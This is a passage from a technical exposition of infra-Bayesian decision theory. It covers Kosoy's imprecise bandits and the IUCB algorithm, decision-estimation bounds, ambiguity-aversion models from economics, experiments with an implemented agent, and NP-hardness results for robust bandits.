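Kosoy suggests replacing each unmanageable description of the world with a tractable hypothesis that contains it. Descriptions that share a regularity can end up in the same hypothesis, which then gets their combined weight. For example, if about a thousand intricate descriptions with a weight of $2^{-30}$ each all imply that the even bits are 0, the hypothesis that the even bits are 0 gets a weight of about $2^{-20}$. On this account, the agent uses probabilities across hypotheses but not within them because its computing power is limited, and an agent with more computing power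 should use finer hypotheses. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the worst case is the best substitute for probabilities the agent can't compute.

The lock illustrates Kosoy's other answer, that weights let the designer demand less under complicated hypotheses. Suppose the code can have any length. The class is still learnable, because a patient agent can try the short codes first and eventually reach any particular code. But at any horizon, some codes are short enough to be worth entering and yet too numerous to search, and under most of those the agent's infra-regret is still almost 0.2. A single bound for every hypothesis therefore requires a limit on how complicated the hypotheses can be. Without such a limit, the designer can use a prior to accept more infra-regret for longer codes. The weights then needn't be anybody's beliefs, and by the theorem any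 positive weights lead to the same guarantee in the limit.

Another reader of Gelb's exposition, Vinayak Pathak, had expected the theory to use sets of distributions differently. The agent would keep ordinary environments as its hypotheses, have a credal set of priors over them, and minimise its expected ordinary regret under the worst of these priors. This is Bayesian regret if the set contains a single prior, and worst-case regret if it contains every possible prior. Kosoy objected that the proposal doesn't address non-realizability, and Pathak agreed. A regret bound for a class of environments doesn't apply if the true environment is outside the class. Expanding the class to include every possible environment doesn't help, because ordinary regret then can't go to zero, as with the coin-toss payouts.

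A similar idea does work with imprecise hypotheses. Kosoy notes that nobody has to use the average, and that the published papers bound the largest infra-regret over the class. An agent that minimised this quantity would need no prior and would still explore. With $\gamma=0.999$, always playing safe has an infra-regret of 0 under I and 0.2 under G, so its largest is 0.2. For the plan with a limit of 4, the largest is about 0.007. The plain maximin agent prefers to play safe because it compares guaranteed rewards, and the guarantee under I is always the lowest. Infra-regret instead measures how far a plan's guaranteed reward falls short of the best guarantee attainable under each hypothesis, so a missed opportunity under G counts for as much as a loss under I. The designer still has to list G as a separate hypothesis, even though every environment in G is also in I. If I were the only hypothesis,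 playing safe would have an infra-regret of 0, and the agent would have no reason to explore.

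## Exploring by optimism between hypotheses

An agent that minimises its largest infra-regret has to compare whole policies before it starts. A simpler way to explore without a prior is to act on the most favourable hypothesis until the evidence contradicts it. The agent still assumes the worst within each hypothesis and is optimistic only about which hypothesis is true.

### Optimism in ordinary bandits

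Ordinary bandit algorithms use this idea for arms whose average payouts are fixed but unknown. The best-known is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". If an arm has paid an average of $\bar r$ over $n$ plays, UCB gives it a score in round $t$ of

$$\bar r+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

and plays the arm with the highest score. The second term is a margin of error, so the score is roughly the highest average payout that is still plausible given the results.

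Suppose that after 100 rounds one arm has given an average reward of 0.6 over 90 plays and another has given 0.5 over 10 plays. Their scores are 0.92 and 1.46, so UCB plays the second arm. The agent gains if that arm is good. Otherwise, more plays shrink the margin of error and the arm's score falls until the agent goes back to the first one.

The margin of error makes sense only if an arm's past and future payouts come from the same distribution. When Murphy can change the odds every round, the agent has no fixed average to estimate.

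### The imprecise version

Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives an optimistic algorithm for bandits with a credal set for each arm. The agent doesn't know these sets, but it has a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm. Let $v_h$ be the best average reward per round that any arm guarantees under hypothesis $h$. If $h$ is true, the agent's regret over $T$ rounds is

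$$T\,v_h-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

Its largest possible value under $h$ is the infra-regret, here as a total over all rounds.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (the "I" stands for "imprecise"), works like this:

1. Keep a list of the hypotheses that the results so far have not contradicted.
2. Choose the hypothesis on the list with the highest guarantee $v_h$.
3. Play the arm that secures this guarantee.
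4. Stay with that arm until its average result differs from everything the hypothesis allows by more than chance can explain. Then cross out the contradicted hypotheses and return to step 2.

The test in step 4 works even though Murphy can pick a different distribution each time. The credal set is convex, so the average of the distributions Murphy picks is also in the set. Over many plays, the average result should come close to that average distribution. If the average result stays well outside the set, the hypothesis is probably false.

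For the safe and risky machines, G guarantees 0.7 a round and I guarantees 0.5. The agent therefore starts with G and plays the risky machine. With 1,000 rounds to play, it might drop G if the average payout after $n$ plays is below

$$0.7-\frac{2.63}{\sqrt n}.$$

With this margin, the agent has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever dropping G if G is true. If the machine never pays, the agent drops G after 15 plays, having earned 7.5 less than it would have on the safe machine. Murphy can do slightly more damage by letting the machine pay 30 percent of the time, so that the agent plays for about 43 rounds and earns about 8.6 less than on the safe machine. At 60 percent, the agent would stay for about 690 rounds but earn more than on the safe machine.

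The optimistic agent doesn't need a weight for G. An agent using an infra-Bayesian mixture that gives G a weight of 0.01 would not test the machine with 100 rounds to play, because it would lose 0.5 if the first test failed and the most it could hope to gain is $0.01\times0.2\times100=0.2$. The optimistic agent tests the machine no matter how few rounds there are. Over five rounds, it might lose 2.5, and it would gain only 1 on average if the chance of a payout were exactly 0.7.

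### Why good results teach the agent so little

Suppose the risky machine pays 80 percent of the time. This contradicts neither G nor I, because each sets only a minimum and can be refuted only by results below it. If G instead gave the chance of a payout as exactly 70 percent, a payout rate of 80 percent over many plays would refute it.

The agent doesn't need the information, because it collects the extra payouts anyway. If it also has a hypothesis under which the chance is never below 0.9, it starts with that one. If the actual chance is 0.8, the agent rejects that hypothesis after about 690 plays, then moves on to G and keeps playing the same machine.

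If outcomes include more than the reward, a hypothesis may turn out to be false without any loss of reward. For example, a machine might show a green or a red light each round. Under one hypothesis, Murphy chooses the light, and the machine pays with probability $z_1$ on green and $z_2$ on red. The guaranteed average is the smaller of $z_1$ and $z_2$. If the machine pays far more often on green than $z_1$, the hypothesis is false even though the agent is earning more than the guarantee.

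### How much the agent can lose

A short argument bounds regret when the agent has $K$ hypotheses that each set only a minimum payout. The agent drops a hypothesis $h$ once the average payout after $n$ plays is more than $c/\sqrt n$ below $v_h$, the payout that $h$ guarantees. The constant $c$ is large enough that a true hypothesis almost certainly survives. The agent always uses the surviving hypothesis with the highest guarantee, so that guarantee is at least the true hypothesis's guarantee, $v$.

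While the agent uses $h$ for $n$ rounds, it earns about $nv_h-c\sqrt n$ or more. It therefore falls at most $c\sqrt n$ behind $nv$. If the $K$ hypotheses are in use for $n_1,\dots,n_K$ rounds, adding up to $T$, the total shortfall is at most

$$c\sqrt{n_1}+\dots+c\sqrt{n_K}\;\le\;c\sqrt{KT}.$$

The regret per round is then at most $c\sqrt{K/T}$. The factor $c$ has to grow with $T$, but only in proportion to $\sqrt{\log T}$, so the regret per round still goes to zero.

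The agent does much better when there is a clear gap. If a false hypothesis guarantees $v+g$, the shortfall while it is in use is at most

$$c\sqrt n-gn\;\le\;\frac{c^2}{4g},$$

however long the agent uses it. For G and I, $g$ is 0.2 and $c^2$ is 6.9, which gives the 8.6 above. Total regret now grows only like the logarithm of $T$.

A continuous class may contain false hypotheses whose guarantees are only just above $v$. A gap between the arms can still help rule them out. If Murphy can't raise any other arm's average reward above $v-g$, a hypothesis under which one of those arms is optimal will fail the test after a number of plays proportional to $c^2/g^2$.

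Kosoy's main bound is for continuous classes in which linear equations define each credal set. The machine with lights is an example, since its hypothesis says that

$$P(\text{green, pays})=z_1P(\text{green}),\qquad P(\text{red, pays})=z_2P(\text{red}).$$

As Appel and Kosoy summarise it, the regret is at most, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$Z^2\left(\frac{1}{\text{sine}}+1\right)R\,\sqrt{WT}.$$

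$Z$ is the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses, and $W$ is the dimension of the equations. The numbers of arms and possible outcomes don't appear, so an agent can have a huge number of arms if a few parameters describe them all.

The other two quantities are geometric and have no counterpart in the classical theory of linear bandits. "Sine" measures the angle at which the set defined by the equations meets the walls of the space of probability distributions, where some outcome has probability zero. A shallow angle makes the bound large. Suppose outcome A pays 1 and outcomes B and C pay nothing, and a hypothesis says that

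$$P(B)=0.01\,\big(P(A)-0.5\big).$$

Probabilities can't be negative, so this implies that A has probability at least 0.5. If A has probability 0.3 and B never happens, the two sides of the equation differ by only 0.002, but the reward is 0.2 below the guarantee. A distribution can nearly satisfy the equation and still be far from every distribution that satisfies it exactly.

$R$ is a generalised condition number. A condition number measures how much a calculation can magnify small errors in its inputs. Here the inputs are averages the agent has observed.

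No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt T$ growth for all such classes, because they include ordinary linear bandits. If two arms differ by about $1/\sqrt T$, $T$ rounds aren't enough to tell them apart reliably, and an agent that uses the worse one half the time loses an amount proportional to $\sqrt T$. Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis, an earlier version of the paper, also proves lower bounds for some special cases. In *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits*, the post that introduced the thesis, Kosoy explains that the title uses "imprecise" instead of "infra-Bayesian" because the bound holds for the worst hypothesis in the class and so isn't Bayesian in any non-trivial sense.

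### When optimism misses useful information

An optimistic agent plays only arms that would be best under some hypothesis. Suppose one of 1,000 machines always pays, the others never do, and a notice board shows which one pays. Looking at the board takes a round and earns nothing, so the board is not the best arm under any hypothesis, and the optimistic agent never looks at it. The agent instead tries the machines one at a time and needs about 500 rounds on average to find the right one. A mixture agent with equal weights would look at the board first.

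This weakness already appears in ordinary bandits. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) proved in *The End of Optimism?* that no algorithm based on optimism achieves the best possible long-run regret in linear bandits, where playing one arm can give information about others. The same is true of Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to the agent's current beliefs and plays the best arm for it.

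Appel and Kosoy developed a method that takes information into account directly. Each hypothesis again gives every action a convex set of distributions over what the agent will observe. (An action can be a complete policy for an episode.)

The method keeps an estimate $\overline M$ of what each action will lead to. To measure how strongly a prediction conflicts with a hypothesis, it uses an asymmetric distance. For sets of distributions $\Psi$ and $\Phi$,

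$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\,\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D(\mu,\nu),$$

where $D(\mu,\nu)$ is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The asymmetric distance is zero if every distribution in $\Psi$ is also in $\Phi$. If the estimate gives the risky machine a 90 percent chance of paying, its distance to G is zero. If it gives 50 percent, the squared distance is about 0.02, and if it gives zero, about 0.45. As with IUCB, a machine that pays more than the minimum is no evidence against G.

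The agent then chooses how often to take each action. One version of the rule picks the probabilities $p$ that minimise

$$\max_{h}\Big(v_h-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[\overline m(a)\big]-\gamma_{\text{info}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\overline M(a)\to h(a))\big]\Big),$$

where $\overline m(a)$ is the reward that the estimate predicts for action $a$. The first two terms give the predicted shortfall from the guarantee of $h$. The last term measures how well the agent's actions would distinguish $h$ from the estimate, and $\gamma_{\text{info}}$ sets how much shortfall the rule accepts in exchange for this information.

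Suppose the estimate gives the risky machine a 45 percent chance of paying, and $\gamma_{\text{info}}=100$. An agent that always played safe would have a shortfall of 0.2 if G were true and would learn nothing about whether it is. The rule makes the agent play the risky machine about 6 percent of the time, even though its estimated payoff is lower than the safe machine's. If the estimate falls to 30 percent, the agent plays it only about 2.4 percent of the time, because each play gives up more expected reward and fewer plays are enough to distinguish G from the estimate. The full algorithm also drops hypotheses whose total conflict with its estimates has grown too large.

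### Estimating with a prediction market

The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. The algorithm keeps an account for each hypothesis and sets the market's odds so that the accounts' total stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds keep conflicting with it, its account tends to grow. Its account can't exceed the fixed total, so the estimates can't stay far from a true hypothesis for long.

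An estimate can agree with a true hypothesis and still be wrong about reward. Suppose a true hypothesis says that an arm pays at least 0.7, and the arm in fact pays 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 agrees with the hypothesis but is too high, so the agent might prefer this arm to a better one. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic account, which grows when the market overestimates rewards.

Let $\beta$ be a bound on the total squared distance between the estimates and a true hypothesis, and let $\alpha$ be a bound on the total overestimate of reward. Both hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. Appel and Kosoy's main theorem is that

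$$\text{regret}\;\le\;2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

The *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient*, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$, measures how much reward the agent may have to give up in a round when its estimate is hard to distinguish from the hypotheses that matter. For a given estimate, it is the minimum over $\gamma_{\text{info}}$ of $\gamma_{\text{info}}\varepsilon^2$ plus the smallest value the choice rule can reach (or zero if that value is negative). The coefficient for the class is the largest value this takes over all possible estimates.

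With a finite class of $|\mathcal H|$ hypotheses, the market achieves

$$\beta\le\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},$$

and $\alpha$ grows like $\sqrt T$. For $\delta=0.001$, two hypotheses give a $\beta$ of 8.3 and a million give 21.4. A large class can still be hard to learn, as with the lock and its million codes, but then the difficulty shows up in $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$.

If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$, and good enough estimates are available, regret grows at most like $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. If it shrinks more slowly than every positive power, no algorithm can achieve this. The upper and lower bounds don't match. For example, if the coefficient is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the upper bound grows like $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound like $T^{1/2}$, ignoring the effect of estimation error.

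For hypotheses defined by linear equations, the theorem reduces the factor $Z^2$ in Kosoy's bound to $Z$. For robust decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, it bounds regret over $T$ episodes by about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. The previous best bound, in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, grows like $T^{2/3}$ but depends less on the number of states. On the same reward scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when $T$ is above $S^7A$, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions. These bounds are in terms of rounds or episodes and don't cover computing time.

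In the post *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, Kosoy calls the market a link to Garrabrant induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by having simulated traders bet on them. Infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant induction both grew out of the problem of uncertainty about facts that are too hard to compute, and Kosoy finds it encouraging that they fit together in this way.

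### Minimum, average and maximum

The ways of combining hypotheses lead to different choices between the safe and risky machines. The table shows the average reward per round over 1,000 rounds in the worst case within each hypothesis. The figures for the last policy are the lower bounds calculated earlier.

| Policy | Under I | Under G | Minimum | Average, equal weights | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
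| Always play safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always play risky | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Play risky until failures lead by 4 | 0.498 | 0.693 | 0.498 | 0.596 | 0.693 |

An agent that takes the minimum chooses the safe machine, and one that takes the average chooses the policy that tests. An agent that takes the maximum chooses the risky machine for every round, with no provision for stopping. Because every environment in G is also in I, this agent ignores I, while the agent that takes the minimum ignores G.

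Economists have studied the maximum as a model of how people choose. Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, describe someone who values a bet $f$ at

$$\max_{P\in\mathbb P}\;\min_{\mu\in P}\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[u(f)],$$

where $\mathbb P$ is a collection of credal sets. They picture a game in which Optimism chooses a set and Pessimism then chooses a distribution from it. With only one set in the collection, this is the maximin rule. If every set contains a single distribution, the person assumes the best. Chandrasekher and colleagues proved that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except uncertainty aversion. Without that axiom, the model can describe people who avoid ambiguous bets on likely events but seek them out on unlikely ones, a pattern that experiments have found.

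IUCB makes the same comparison as the dual-self rule, but it can later drop the hypothesis it chose. Chandrasekher and colleagues extend separate updating to their dual-self model. Under this update, an agent with hypotheses I and G would never leave the risky machine, because G allows failures in any round but always implies at least a 0.7 chance of a payout on the next play. After 1,000 failures in a row, the agent would still expect at least 0.7 from the next play. IUCB avoids this by dropping G when the results become too unlikely under it, so its caution comes from this statistical test.

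### Partial aversion to ambiguity

Between the average and the minimum there is a continuous range of rules. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, consider someone who has probabilities for several possible distributions but dislikes not knowing which one is right. For example, a manager may hear different chances of success from several experts and have a view about how credible each one is. If distribution $\pi_i$ has weight $w_i$, the value of a bet $f$ is

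$$\sum_i w_i\,\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[u(f)]\big),$$

with $\varphi$ an increasing function. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, this gives the same choices as ordinary expected utility. If $\varphi$ is concave, an improvement counts for more where expected utility is low, so the person prefers bets that do tolerably well under every distribution.

Klibanoff and colleagues wanted to separate what a person believes from how the person feels about ambiguity. In the maximin model, a larger set of distributions could mean less information or more aversion. In theirs, the weights describe beliefs and the shape of $\varphi$ describes attitude. A special case is

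$$\varphi(x)=-\frac1\alpha e^{-\alpha x},$$

where $\alpha$ (unrelated to the bound above) measures aversion. As $\alpha$ increases without limit, the rule approaches the maximin rule.

Applying $\varphi$ to each hypothesis's worst-case value makes an infra-Bayesian mixture averse to the uncertainty between hypotheses as well. With equal weights and 1,000 rounds, the policy that stops when failures lead by 4 then beats playing safe as long as $\alpha$ is below about 347. That is an extreme level of aversion, since someone with $\alpha=347$ would pay only 0.002 for a bet worth 1 under one of two equally likely hypotheses and 0 under the other. With 10,000 rounds, the limit rises to about 3,470. For any finite $\alpha$ and any positive weight on G, a patient enough agent will test the machine, because the possible loss per round shrinks towards zero while the possible gain doesn't. Patience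 makes no difference only at the maximin extreme, where $\alpha$ is infinite.

In the smooth model, people can sometimes learn which distribution is right. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives axioms for the model and studies the case where the person believes that data can reveal the true distribution. An agent with hypotheses I and G can't be sure of learning which one is true, because any pattern of payouts possible under G is also possible under I. It can still learn which policy to follow, because its guarantees require only that it do well under every true hypothesis.

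### An ambiguous prior

If the agent has a convex set $C$ of priors over hypotheses, as Kosoy allows, it can value a policy at

$$\min_{w\in C}\sum_i w_iV_{h_i}(\pi).$$

Kosoy also applies the idea to regret, so that the agent minimises

$$\max_{w\in C}\sum_i w_iR_{h_i}(\pi).$$

If $C$ contains one prior, this is the average infra-regret. If it contains every prior, it is the largest infra-regret over the hypotheses.

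The two formulas rank policies the same way with a single prior, but can rank them differently with several. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the weight of G can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The lowest value of always playing safe is 0.5, while that of the policy with a limit of 4 is 0.498, which occurs when G has no weight. An agent that maximizes the lowest value therefore plays safe. The largest regret of playing safe is $0.5\times0.2=0.1$, while that of the policy with a limit of 4 is at most about 0.005, so an agent that minimizes the largest regret tests the machine.

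A designer who is unsure of the weights and wants the agent to explore should therefore use regret, which counts a missed opportunity under G as a loss.

### Learnability as a test of decision rules

Kosoy has also asked which rules could replace the minimum *inside* a hypothesis. Decision theorists usually justify a rule by axioms about preferences, but Kosoy judges it by whether natural classes of hypotheses are learnable for an agent that uses it. As far as Kosoy knows, nobody had used this criterion before.

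As mentioned earlier, a fixed blend of the best and worst cases passes. For some number $t$ between 0 and 1, it values a policy at

$$t\max_{\mu\in h}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]+(1-t)\min_{\mu\in h}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U].$$

Suppose a safe machine pays 0.5, and an agent has three hypotheses about a new machine: it always pays 1, it never pays, or it can pay anything in any round. A patient agent can play the new machine until it has clearly fallen behind the safe one, and then switch. The agent earns about 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second. Under the third, it earns 1 at best and about 0.5 at worst, and no policy can improve on either. The same policy therefore learns all three hypotheses, whatever $t$ is.

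A sum of the worst cases for two kinds of reward fails in general. Suppose a safe machine gives 0.3 of each kind, for a value of 0.6. A second machine gives either one unit of apples or one unit of pears each round, and there are three hypotheses about it:

| Hypothesis about the second machine | Value of always playing it | Value of always playing safe |
|---|---|---|
| Always apples | $1+0=1$ | 0.6 |
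| Always pears | $0+1=1$ | 0.6 |
| Apples or pears, as Murphy chooses | $0+0=0$ | 0.6 |

To do well under the first two hypotheses, the agent must keep playing the second machine whether it gives only apples or only pears. Under the third hypothesis, Murphy can produce either pattern. The lowest expected number of apples is then close to 0, because the machine might give only pears, and the same holds for pears, because it might give only apples. The agent's value is close to 0 when it could have had 0.6, so no policy learns all three hypotheses.

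The rule adds two minima from different environments, although only one environment can be real. An agent that took the worst case of the total reward would have no difficulty, because the second machine always gives one unit.

According to Kosoy, rules whose value can only rise when a hypothesis allows more distributions, such as taking the best case, also seem to pass. Kosoy doesn't find these rules interesting, because they amount to assuming that whatever the agent can't predict will cooperate with it. Adding such a rule to a worst-case rule fails in general, although the blend above is an exception.

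Whether any other continuous rule passes is an open problem, and nobody seems to have published an answer. If one does, it might lead to a useful generalisation of infra-Bayesianism. If none does, learnability would be a new argument for the maximin rule, though it would not by itself exclude the blends.

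## An implemented agent and the cost of computing

The policy with the highest mixture value explores whenever exploring is worth it, but an agent still has to compute that policy. The first working infra-Bayesian agent, which its developers described in May 2026, avoids most of this computation by looking only one step ahead.

### How the agent works

The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states, so its actions never change which options it has later. In theory, each hypothesis is an infinite set of the pairs $(m,b)$ that consistent updating requires. But a minimum over a convex set always occurs at a corner, so the software stores only the corners that can determine a worst case. For example, if a machine's chance of paying lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the two ends of that range are enough to find the worst case for the next play.

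For slot machines, the software records how often the agent has played each arm and how often that arm has paid. These counts are sufficient if the odds never change, but they leave out the order of the results. The software therefore can't represent a machine that pays ten times and then stops, which hypothesis I allows.

At each step, the agent computes the worst-case expected reward of every policy in a finite list, which includes some randomised policies. It draws an action from the best policy and updates every stored pair after seeing the result.

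The software can assign prior weights to hypotheses, but weights alone would not make a one-step agent explore. With equal weights on G and I, the agent would play safe, as in the one-round example. It would then learn nothing and face the same choice in the next round.

### What the experiments found

The developers first checked that the agent matches an ordinary Bayesian agent when there is nothing to be pessimistic about. In four two-armed bandits, the two agents behaved identically when given the same hypotheses and random numbers.

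Their main experiment used the two arms described earlier, with ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, so it loses at most 0.3 a round compared with the better arm. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm is better can lose 0.5 a round. The developers simulated one run of each agent's worst case. They point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is only over Bayesian agents with badly chosen priors.

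Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing 1 dollar. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent followed the best policy, taking only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55 percent accurate and both boxes when it was less accurate. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to explore.

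The last experiment shows how much reward the agent loses by being cautious. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world each play of the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The agent can switch arms after such a loss, so this is not a trap in the sense used earlier. The agent considers the two arrangements of the arms equally likely, but assigns no probabilities to safe and risky worlds and assumes the worse of the two.

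The developers compared the infra-Bayesian agent with two kinds of Bayesian agent, a greedy one that plays the arm with the highest expected reward and one that uses Thompson sampling. The reported regrets imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that the chance of the large loss was 1 percent per play. The percentages are consistent with 200 runs per setting.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a large loss | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
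|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Greedy, expects 99% | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Thompson, expects 99% | 8% | 38.4 | 115.2 |
| 99% | Greedy, expects 1% | 64.5% | 624 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson, expects 1% | 64.5% | 580.8 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 1% | Thompson, expects 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 7.6 |

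When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is 39.6, which corresponds to playing the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. An agent that chose arms by coin toss would have a regret of about 20 in a safe world.

The agent learns which arm is better but uses this knowledge to avoid that arm. In a risky world, the better arm is worth $0.7-10=-9.3$ a play on average, and the other is worth 0.3. A payout suggests that an arm is the better one and therefore the dangerous one, so the agent switches to the other.

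This calculation gives the agent no reason to find out whether the world is safe. When the arms tie, as they do at the start, the agent chooses at random. Otherwise, it learns only from plays it would have made anyway.

Putting prior weights on the safe and risky worlds would remove the excessive caution, but the agent would still need a good prior. Each kind of world is a precise hypothesis here, so an agent with weights would be the greedy Bayesian from the table. Once it knew which arm was better, it would play that arm if the risky world had a weight below 4 percent. Experience might not correct a wrong weight in time, because even in a risky world, 100 plays of the better arm produce no large loss 37 percent of the time. The stopping rule for hypotheses G and I worked because it limited the possible loss to 2, whereas a single play here can lose 1,000.

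None of these experiments gives prior weights to several imprecise hypotheses, so none tests the kind of infra-Bayesian mixture that matters for exploration. They also don't test whether the agent will give up reward now to earn more later. The developers list continuous states, large classes of hypotheses and planning over several steps as future work.

### The cost of looking further ahead

The agent has to compare plans that cover many rounds to explore for the reason the theory gives, and the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of rounds. With the safe and risky machines, there are 2 deterministic plans for one round and 6 for two. Two of those six start with the safe machine and differ only in the second choice. The other four start with the risky machine, since the agent can plan either choice after a payout and either choice after a failure. There are 42 plans for three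 rounds, 3,263,442 for five and about 10 trillion for six.

An ordinary Bayesian agent can work backwards from the last round instead of listing every plan, because the best way to continue after one result doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after another. For a mixture agent, the best way to continue may depend on that, because Murphy's worst-case choice depends on the whole plan.

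Fortunately, the agent doesn't need the very best plan. If the regret of some learner is at most $\varepsilon$ per round under every hypothesis, its average infra-regret is also at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the prior. The policy $\pi^*$ with the highest mixture value can't have a negative average infra-regret, so

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)=\bar R(\pi)-\bar R(\pi^*)\le\varepsilon .$$

A fast learner with low regret is therefore close to optimal for every prior, and it doesn't need to calculate with the weights.

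### When fast learning is possible

Kosoy and Pathak study which bandits have such a learner. They use the framework of Kosoy's imprecise bandits, which they call "robust bandits". Regret is again how far the learner's reward falls short of what the best arm guarantees under the true hypothesis.

Kosoy's earlier work bounded the regret of IUCB but not its computing time. Kosoy and Pathak require computing time to grow at most polynomially with the number of rounds $T$ and the size of the problem's description. They also require regret to grow at most like $T^c$ for some $c<1$. If regret per round only had to shrink, however slowly, a learner could meet the requirement by delaying even exponentially long calculations until they were short compared with the play that came before them.

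Fast learning is easy when there are only a few arms. Exp3, one of the adversarial bandit algorithms mentioned earlier, is enough. It needs no hypotheses, so a patient agent whose only goal is low regret faces no computational problem in choosing between the safe and risky machines.

The main result of Kosoy and Pathak covers infinitely many arms. The arms form one ball and the outcomes form another, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the average outcome to the arm. Suppose an arm is a dial setting $x$ between $-1$ and 1, and each play produces a point in a disc of radius 1. The reward is the point's height above the bottom of the disc. Under one hypothesis, the average horizontal position is $0.6x+0.2$, and under another it is $0.6x-0.2$.

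Neither hypothesis restricts the height, so Murphy can put the point on the lower edge of the disc, which rises towards the sides. Under the first hypothesis, $x=1$ puts the point at horizontal position 0.8 and guarantees a reward of 0.4, while $x=-1$ puts it at $-0.4$ and guarantees only about 0.08. Under the second hypothesis, the results for the two settings are swapped.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes it has seen so far. It scores each arm by

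$$\min_y\big[r(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $p$ measures how unlike past results an outcome $y$ would be. A bad outcome lowers the score less if the learner has seen nothing like it, which makes the learner optimistic about unfamiliar arms. It plays the arm with the highest score until the accumulated results are surprising enough, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles the square of the ellipsoid's volume, so the number of enlargements grows only like the logarithm of $T$.

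Kosoy and Pathak prove that this learner runs in polynomial time and that its regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. A simpler version that plays in blocks of fixed length has regret growing like $T^{2/3}$. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to $\sqrt T$, working from the researchers' notes.

The hardest step is finding the arm with the highest score, because each score is a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite that minimum as a maximum, which turns the step into a single maximisation. This problem has six quadratic constraints regardless of its dimension, and a known algorithm solves such problems quickly when the number of constraints is fixed. Using balls makes this possible because a single quadratic inequality describes a ball.

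### Small changes that make learning hard

A cube needs more inequalities as its dimension grows, and fast learning then becomes impossible unless every problem in the class NP has a fast algorithm (possibly a randomised one), which few computer scientists believe. Kosoy and Pathak prove the same for two other changes to their model:

| Arms | Possible outcomes | Equations | Fast learner with low regret |
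|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Yes |
| Short list | Ball | Linear | Yes, with Exp3 |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard |
| Polytope, such as a cube | Ball | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Outcome coefficients also depend on the arm | NP-hard |

The simplex is an important case because it is the natural way to describe finitely many outcomes. Each of its points assigns a probability to every outcome.

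In the hard cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the agent knows which hypothesis is true. For the simplex and the cube, Kosoy and Pathak turn any network into a hypothesis whose best arm reveals how to split the network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding such a split is a standard NP-hard problem. A fast learner would solve it, because one could run the learner in a simulation where Murphy always picks a worst outcome and take the arm from a random round. With probability at least two thirds, that arm would be nearly the best.

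Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. In another construction, each hypothesis corresponds to a hidden group of $k$ points out of $n$, and each arm is a guess at the group. Under a given hypothesis, the guarantee of a guess is the share of the hidden group's pairs that the guess contains. An agent that knew the hypothesis would name the group.

But Murphy can show the agent the same network in every round, one where all the points in the hidden group are joined to each other. The reward is then the share of pairs in the agent's guess that are joined. To keep its regret low, the agent has to find a fully joined group, or *clique*, of $k$ points, which is NP-hard.

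The agent sees the whole network in the first round, so more exploration would not help. It lacks only the time to work out what the network implies. With $n=100$ and $k=20$ there are about $5\times10^{20}$ possible groups. A mixture agent starts with equal weights on all of them, and the network rules out every group that isn't a clique. To update its prior exactly, the agent would have to know which groups are left.

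### What this means for a rich prior

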